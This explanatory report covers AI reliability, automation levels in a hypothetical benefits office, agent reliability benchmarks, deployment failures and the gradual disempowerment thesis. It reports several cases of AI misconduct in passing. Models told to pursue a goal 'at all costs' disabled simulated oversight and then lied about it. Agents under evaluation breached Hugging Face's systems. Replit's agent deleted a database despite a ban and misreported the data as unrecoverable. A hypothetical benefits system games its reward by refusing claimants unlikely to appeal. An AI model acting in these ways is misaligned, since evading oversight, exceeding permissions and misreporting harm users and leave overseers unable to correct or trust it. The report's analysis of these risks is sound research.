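# AI reliability, human agency and established power: the risks and the evidence

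## How AI enters decisions, and what could go wrong

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions they used to make unaided, such as which patient a nurse should see first or which job applicant gets an interview. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess the technology. Some newer systems, called AI agents, can also take actions such as sending messages, editing files or making purchases. Using AI for part of a decision can save time and catch mistakes, but it can also change who really decides. Researchers disagree about whom that change will favour.

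The subject is older than today's AI. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. Carmakers and regulators now use a similar scale for self-driving vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them. Following that change requires distinguishing formal authority, the right to make a decision, from effective influence, the real power over its outcome.

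### One claim, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker with a damaged back applies for a disability benefit. His file is forty pages long, and a caseworker at the benefits office has the legal right to grant or refuse the claim.

When AI only drafts, a caseworker reads the file and decides, and the system writes the letter. She holds the formal authority and nearly all of the effective influence. Her influence decreases if she also asks the system to summarize the forty-page file, because she will probably not consider a surgeon's report that the summary omits. Drafting can affect judgment too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and the model's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of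 ways to classify agents, warns of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy.

When AI recommends, it processes the file and proposes an answer, perhaps "refuse", with reasons. The caseworker still signs, and the decision is still legally hers. How much influence she keeps depends on how often she would overrule a wrong proposal. She is less likely to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort, and when they already thought well of AI. A benefits office could unintentionally produce the same effect with a form that requires one click to agree but a written justification to disagree.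 Whoever designed that form would have gained some influence over the claim.

When AI decides subject to human approval, the system settles the claim and the caseworker either releases the result or stops it. How useful her veto is depends on how much time and information she has. An office might require her approval for every decision or only for some. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, describes an "approver" whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action. In a benefits office run that way, most claims would never reach a person, and the rule for flagging cases would matter more than the caseworker's diligence. The paper also lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise cautions that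 a human reviewer, whether at the end of a workflow or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It prefers to assign people to tasks with high uncertainty, deep dependence on context or a need for ethical judgment.

When AI decides alone, the payment or refusal goes out before any official has looked at the file. Staff can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, calls this arrangement "human-out-of-the-loop". The benefits office still has formal authority under the statute, and a tribunal can still overturn the result. The caseworker has lost effective influence, though not necessarily to the machine. That influence may now lie with a minister, who can tighten the rules for every claimant overnight without having to persuade any staff, or with the company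 that trains and updates the system. If nobody can work out why the system turns down claims for back injuries, it may lie with no one.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a minister can control total spending while a caseworker controls nothing. The definition also implies that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

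The claimant and the caseworker both risk losing human agency, the capacity to form their own judgments and make choices that change what happens. The caseworker also risks deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task. After some years of approving decisions, she may no longer be able to judge a difficult file, which matters if the office wants to return to its old procedure.

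For institutions and societies, the risks concern two kinds of power. Institutional power is the capacity of bodies such as courts, legislatures, universities and civil services to make decisions that others accept. A benefits office relies on it when a claimant accepts a refusal as legitimate. Oligarchic power is control over a society's main decisions by a few people through wealth, office or ownership of key resources. It would grow if a few owners supplied, and could quietly adjust, the systems used to decide benefit claims, loan applications and court cases.

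### Two worries about reliability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. Suppose two systems each handle 95% of claims correctly. One makes small errors in the amounts, scattered across all kinds of claimants. The other refuses everyone with a certain rare illness, and sometimes gives different answers for the same file. An office could plan around the first system's errors but not the second's.

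Organisations may put AI systems into trusted roles that the systems cannot fill reliably. People may also stop checking a system that seldom fails. Better engineering makes failures rarer, but it may well make people check less.

A hypothetical example shows how a system's error rate and its reviewers' attention interact. If the system gets a share *e* of claims wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of all claims end in a wrong decision. With a system that errs in 10% of claims and alert reviewers who catch nine errors in ten, that is 1%. With a system that errs in 0.1% of claims and reviewers who have stopped reading, it is 0.1%. Claimants are better off in the second case, and the reviewers' inattention is sensible, since someone who handles fifty claims a day would meet an error only about once in twenty working days. But if a faulty update raises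 that system's error rate to 10%, all those errors will reach claimants, and the office may learn of them only from appeals.

### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 found

More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use covers people who use AI to cause harm, for instance through fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions include reliability failures and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

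The evidence is strongest for reliability failures, because they have already caused harm. Bengio and colleagues, who define reliability broadly as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends, list court briefs that cited non-existent precedents, medical misdiagnoses, and discount fares for bereaved passengers that were not in the airline's policy. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Other failures arise when a system meets unfamiliar inputs, misuses a tool, or its actions conflict with those of other agents. Systems generally became more reliable during 2025, and fabricated answers became less common, but no combination of methods achieved the reliability that critical domains require. Agents also give people fewer chances to intervene before a mistake causes harm. The evidence on agents is less complete than that on chatbots,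 because tests lack common standards, some faults appear only in real use, and there was little data on how interacting agents fail once deployed.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A likely source of the harmful propensity is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, owners or users intend. Bengio and colleagues' evidence on this came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a real loss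 of control, and reported that experts disagreed deeply about how likely it was.

That judgment was soon out of date. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and people managed to halt the incident.

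The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, which greater competence reduces, from actions that consistently serve a goal in conflict with the user's intentions, which greater competence can strengthen. For example, if a benefits system were rewarded in training for a low number of appeals, a clever version might learn to refuse the claimants least likely to appeal, and it would do so very consistently.

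A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to "active" cases, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. This matters a good deal for the benefits office. In "passive" cases, AI is widely adopted and people lose control by relying on it too much for decisions. Bengio and colleagues cover these cases only in part, under human autonomy, where the evidence is newer and more limited.

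On one account, autonomy is a capacity for self-rule. It requires authenticity, which is having values and motives of one's own, and agency, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence supports both. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In another study, of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people less inclined to reflect may use the tools more. The evidence for automation bias is better, since some of it comes from randomised experiments, though the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions (chatbots built for emotional engagement) to greater loneliness, while others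 find less loneliness or no measurable effect on social health.

Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, little access to companies' data on real conversations, and few long-term studies. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to weaker institutions. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly described the existing evidence as snapshots that do not show how effects build up over time. Employers can check their own staff for over-reliance on AI without waiting for better evidence. One proposal is to run periodic "reliance drills". A benefits office, for example, might slip a few wrong recommendations into the queue to see whether staff catch them.

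None of the eight risk sections in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mainly about the distribution of power. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability.

### Five views, and where they part

One view is that the main danger comes from unreliable AI systems in positions of trust. The gradual disempowerment thesis is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces them in each, without any AI seizing power. Other writers expect a few people to gain control over everyone else by owning or commanding the most capable systems. A fourth view is that the rulers, owners and institutions that hold power today could lose it as they come to depend on AI. A fifth view, opposed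 to all of these, is that people and institutions will stay in control and AI will be a powerful but governable tool.

The disagreement turns largely on five questions:

- Do people still use their own judgment when AI advises them?
- Does human review still work as systems improve and errors become rare?
- Do owners and rulers control the AI they use?
- Is power becoming more concentrated, and if so, in whose hands?
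- Can people take back decisions that they have handed to AI?

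## The view that the main danger is unreliable systems in positions of trust

On this view, people lose control of decisions because institutions give authority to systems that do not deserve it. A benefits office might let a system settle claims because its average score is good, but an average hides how the errors are spread and how bad the worst ones are. Claimants harmed by an error usually discover it first. To correct it, they have to learn that software made the decision, work out what went wrong and find documents to prove it, often while short of money. Those who give up do not appear in the appeal statistics, so the office can go on believing that the system works.

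This account depends on two claims: that systems with good average scores are less dependable than the scores suggest, and that the people they harm cannot get the errors corrected. It does not require an AI with goals of its own or capabilities that no system yet has. Researchers have tested the first claim on benchmarks, while the evidence on the second comes mainly from public scandals.

### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

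In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how dependable AI agents are, separately from how often they succeed. The group, based at Princeton University, found the same four concerns in how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and turned them into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
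|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How far cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
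| | Environment | How much survives a change in data formats or tool names |
| | Wording | How much survives a paraphrase of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80% |
| | Discrimination | Whether its confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | How close its confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
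| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

Outcome consistency is an example of a metric that ignores accuracy. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on 4 of 5 runs has *p* = 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds on all five.

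The scale is harsh, since one run that differs from the other four lowers the score by almost two thirds. The formula in the preprint was harsher still and, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Readers spotted the mistake and the group corrected it, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The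 researchers also paraphrased each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. Another language model then checked the records for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was.

Calibration improved noticeably across model generations, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Recent models also committed fewer rule violations, such as skipping an identity check, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Most agents handled tool failures well.

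Consistency barely improved. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* reports outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72 for the 12 agents it lists. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Many also handled a broken tool better than a reworded request.

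Agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but on GAIA they stagnated or got worse. In the tracker's combined scores, the most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored 0.54 for this ability, called discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. A benefits office could not use that agent's confidence to decide which claims a caseworker should see.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The tracker's scores support a milder version of this claim. The lowest-ranked agent had an accuracy of 17% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked had 75% and 0.87. Reliability started high, partly because robustness was already near its ceiling, so it had little room to rise. The highest-ranked agent's distance from a perfect score was about 70% smaller for accuracy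 and about 58% smaller for reliability, so reliability still lagged, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

The group admits other limits. The two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software framework, when another might have changed its results. A language model that judges safety can be unreliable too. The choice and weighting of metrics is partly subjective. The researchers also switched off deliberate randomness in a model's output wherever they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They reasonably left safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

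### Results for newer models

The newest models in the Princeton study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have since appeared, and other benchmarks test some of them with a simpler measure, the share of tasks a model completes successfully on every attempt.

On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single attempts but in all eight attempts on only 44% of tasks. If its attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 5%, so most of its failures must fall on particular tasks. An office can plan around these failures once it knows which tasks they are. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of single attempts and in all eight on 13% of tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on single attempts but succeeded in all eight on 18% of tasks. Astra was therefore less dependable than Sol, although it solved more tasks at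 least once (76% against 64%).

The ranking was different in software engineering. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A model's consistency in one job is therefore a poor guide to its consistency in another.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used the tasks closest to a benefits office's work. It tested 18 models on 507 business requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, running each request 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged a 66.5% success rate but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. For Kimi-K3, a leading open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. In many failed runs, the agent made changes to the records that were valid in form and finished without any sign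 of trouble, so an office that watched only for error messages would have missed these failures.

### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more as jobs get longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the job, then a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes modest improvements valuable. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps that an agent has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 690.

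The steps in a real task are seldom independent. Models in that study made more errors when the text they were working from contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models were no better in this respect, though models that reason at length before answering were less affected.

Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the individual tasks. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to complete about 35% of the longest chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step. But a model that could handle the early tasks in a chain could usually handle the later ones too. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how errors can compound and is not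 a forecast of how real agents will perform.

The calculation changes most when an agent can detect and repair its errors. If it errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has just over a million moves. The system prompted a language model separately for each move, repeated the prompt until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, and solved the puzzle without an error. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1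 − *p*)ᵏ). With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the vote picks a wrong move roughly once in 100 million moves.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a benefits system misread a rule the same way each time, the wrong reading would win the vote. The researchers had also divided the puzzle into steps beforehand. Correcting a mistake requires that it can be undone, and Wan and colleagues note that an agent connected to live systems cannot retry without consequences.

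### Failures in deployment

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to change nothing. Its messages then wrongly described the data as unrecoverable. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests for severe errors, and for whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletions when it was reworded, could have revealed the weakness before release. They made this judgment in hindsight and did not test the Replit agent. Lemkin was also unusually well placed for a victim, because he saw the damage at once, knew which company was responsible and had a large audience.

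New York City's chatbot for business owners could harm people who had less chance to object. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving advice that would break the law if followed, for example that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. An owner who followed that advice risked a penalty, but the worker who lost the tips had never used the chatbot and would have had no reason to suspect that the city's website had caused the loss.

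Redress is possible when an independent body can order it. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The passenger had relied on a specific statement, knew which company had made it and could complain at little cost.

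Such stories can't be used to work out how often systems fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that a count of incidents gives a failure rate only if someone also records how much people used the system. Ten bad answers might come from a hundred conversations or from ten million. The cases are better evidence of what happens after a failure, and the most instructive examples of that are two government programmes that predate AI agents.

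Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Where recipients did not supply further details, the software spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without work would therefore appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so to owe money. Automation also removed the staff who had checked such mismatches by hand, and the number of cases grew from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

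Recipients had a formal right of appeal, but in practice they had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips from employers that no longer existed. People who had moved might never see the letter, and some first heard of the debt from a collection agency. Many did not know that averaging had produced the figure, so they could not say what was wrong with it.

Some of those who reached a tribunal won. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but these decisions were not published. The government neither challenged them in a higher court nor applied them to anyone else, so it could lose individual cases and keep using the method. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method might be unlawful. A Federal Court case finally settled the matter in November 2019, and the government later refunded about 381,000 people. A royal commission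 concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and for some years not having Dutch nationality counted as a risk factor. Officials then treated small faults, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. They demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents, some of whom were told to repay tens of thousands of euros.

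These parents could appeal too, but many never learned what they had done wrong, and some received case files with whole pages blacked out. Officials refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Going to court did not help, because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the law required full repayment however small the mistake. Officials could cite this interpretation, and the court largely accepted their account of the facts. The national ombudsman had criticised the tax administration in 2017, but most families waited years longer for relief. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

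Neither scandal is an example of erratic software. Robodebt's software would have scored a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, because the same records always produced the same debt, but it applied a faulty rule that officials had chosen. The Dutch risk model selected families for scrutiny, but officials and judges made the decisions that put them in debt. Both cases support the claim about redress far more strongly than the claim that AI is undependable. They also suggest that consistency can make a wrong rule more harmful, because the same error is repeated in every case of the same kind.

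### Whether greater capability will bring reliability

One objection is that reliability will improve with capability, and there is good evidence for this. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its paper on the method, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the trend mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In Wan and colleagues' tests, frontier models' rate of success on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate, while the gap for one small model was 26 points.

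Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only for an agent that never fails, which is trivially consistent, and that no current agent is close to this on realistic tasks. Two agents that do fail can have the same accuracy and still differ in ways that matter. For example, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can identify and withhold, while the other fails on a different set each time.

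In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. They acknowledge that agents would reach a perfect reliability score in about three years if the trend in their scores continued in a straight line. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a hunch, as they more or less admit, and progress since the post has been quick.

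Current benchmarks cannot show whether a system is reliable enough for a position of trust. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For less than once in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. The airline tasks in the Princeton study gave 130 basic runs per agent. METR's 50% threshold is used to estimate the length of task a system completes half the time, so it doesn't measure rare failures. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present set of tasks. An office considering a system to settle disability claims would have to test it on the office's own files, and test it again whenever the system or the rules change.

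How reliable a system needs to be depends on what it is allowed to do. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. They recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into service. Such a threshold would guard against a system like Replit's, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, whose victims needed a ruling that bound the government in every similar case.

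## The view that people lose influence as AI replaces them

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that makes no mistakes and treats like cases alike. This could reassure someone who mainly fears unreliable systems, but it would worry someone who accepts the gradual disempowerment thesis. They would worry because the office no longer needs its caseworkers, and a government that can do without people has less reason to care what they want.

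*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the thesis in detail. It calls an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not it is just. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to. An economy needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on, so each has to serve people at least tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people more than votes or boycotts do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

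Their argument has six steps, which differ a good deal in how much evidence stands behind them.

| Step | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people | Observed, though very unevenly across countries and periods |
| They do so partly because they need people's work and thought | History supports it, but nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from need |
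| AI takes over most of that work and thought, so people lose influence | Forecast |
| Where these systems already reward harm to people, AI pursues the rewards more effectively | Observed on a small scale, as with addictive online feeds; otherwise forecast |
| Losses in one system cause losses in the others | Observed where companies have used wealth to shape laws and opinion; forecast for AI |
| People can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and cannot undo this | Forecast |

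The argument depends most heavily on the forecast that AI will take over most work and thought. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. METR has found that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks, which makes the assumption reasonable for AI's capabilities. But employers may keep people whom AI could replace, for example because customers prefer dealing with people or the law requires it.

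### The economy

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output had stayed near 60% for over a century. People produced and bought most things. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because someone else wants that person's work. This system serves people fairly well without anyone having to plan it.

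Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do. AI could learn to choose the sum too, and then people may have no better job to move to. People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers, unless someone gives them another income.

Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI. A company whose staff check every purchase will be slower than a rival that lets AI do the buying. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions when they employ people, but they have hardly any comparable obligations for AI. Deskilling across a whole society could begin before AI is any good at the work, as students and firms stop investing in skills they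 expect it to acquire.

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. This may be right, but it makes the thesis hard to test early, because rising wages are as consistent with it as falling wages.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, perhaps through state payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment requires much more than job losses, because AI systems would have to control a large share of spending, either in their own right or on behalf of owners who no longer direct it.

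### The state

Rulers have had to bargain with people whose money and service they needed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

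AI could weaken each of these constraints. Automated surveillance and weapons need fewer people who might disobey, and could let a government stop a protest before it begins. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI. Governments have ordinary reasons to adopt such systems, which are cheaper than officials, do not take bribes and may be essential if a rival state has them.

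The effect on taxation is the easiest to work through. Suppose workers in a hypothetical country earn 200 billion dollars a year and pay 40% of it, or 80 billion, in tax. Companies pay another 20 billion. A training programme that costs 5 billion and raises wages by 10% would increase tax receipts by 8 billion, so even a finance minister with no interest in workers' welfare would approve it. A year-long strike by a tenth of the workforce would cost the treasury 8 billion, so the government would have a good reason to negotiate.

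Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Wages have fallen to 20 billion and yield 8 billion in tax, while AI firms earn 300 billion in profit and pay 120 billion in tax. The treasury is richer and could give every citizen a comfortable income. But the training programme would now bring in only 0.8 billion, a loss of 4.2 billion. If the government spent the same 5 billion on power stations for data centres, and AI profits rose by 5%, it would collect an extra 6 billion. The strike would cost the government 0.8 billion, while an AI firm with a tenth of the industry's profits could cost it 12 billion by moving abroad.

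The government in this country no longer has a financial reason to fund the training, but it still faces elections and may well fund it at a loss if it fears being voted out. The financial reason matters most where elections are weak, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work would also lose less by weakening elections.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. It exaggerates when it says most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens receive extensive public services but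 cannot vote for a national government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of a government's income if they are established before it happens.

The example also assumes that the state can tax AI firms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models an automated British economy, suggests that ordinary corporate tax would raise almost nothing from them, because firms in Britain would pay licence fees to the owners of the AI and deduct those fees from their taxable profits. A levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the fees as they left the country, would still raise money. A government without either would lose its tax revenue from wages and collect little to replace it, and its citizens could then be poor as well as powerless.

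### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that compete and spread, much as biologists treat genes. Some spread because they help people, like a recipe or a good way to settle disputes. Others exploit people's weaknesses. Until now they have all needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI can create and pass on culture by itself, and may become part of the audience for it. A belief could then keep spreading even if it was disastrous for people.

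One real example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the exchanges, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became part of the data used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through public writing. But people did much of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them, so the example is weak evidence that culture can spread without people.

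People could lose influence over culture even while making more of it than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. AI companions and personalised entertainment could have a similar effect on human culture as a whole. They could also change it quickly, leaving people less time to grow wary than they had with spam.

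The change might start with people who work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that workers will first lose out to teams of people working with AI assistants, and only later to AI alone. If the assistants distort a team's judgments, and the team wins anyway because it is faster, then important work will drift from human values while people are still doing it. This is a conjecture about how effects on individuals might add up, and the study did not observe it.

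### How losses spread

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so one system might correct problems in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby against rules that protect them and pay for media that present the change as natural. If it succeeded, it would have more money to spend on both.

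Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also make people more vulnerable in another. If the government in the tax example pays everyone an income, it makes up for their lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them. A government that polices AI-made culture on citizens' behalf gains power over what they believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government may also give AI-made culture more influence over it, because their votes may reflect what that culture has taught them.

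The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why these connections would not keep all three systems healthy, given that the systems start out healthy. Mutual reinforcement strengthens whatever trend already exists, so the thesis depends on something else starting the decline. The most likely cause is pressure on firms to replace workers, which makes the economic forecast more important than the order of the six steps suggests.

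### Why the thesis needs no coup and no malicious AI

In this account, people can lose influence without anyone intending it. A shop owner replaces the shop's buyers with AI because a competitor has done so, and a defence minister automates because a neighbouring army has. A lonely person talks to a chatbot because it is patient. Each of them gets what they wanted, and the AI systems do what they are asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss of influence.

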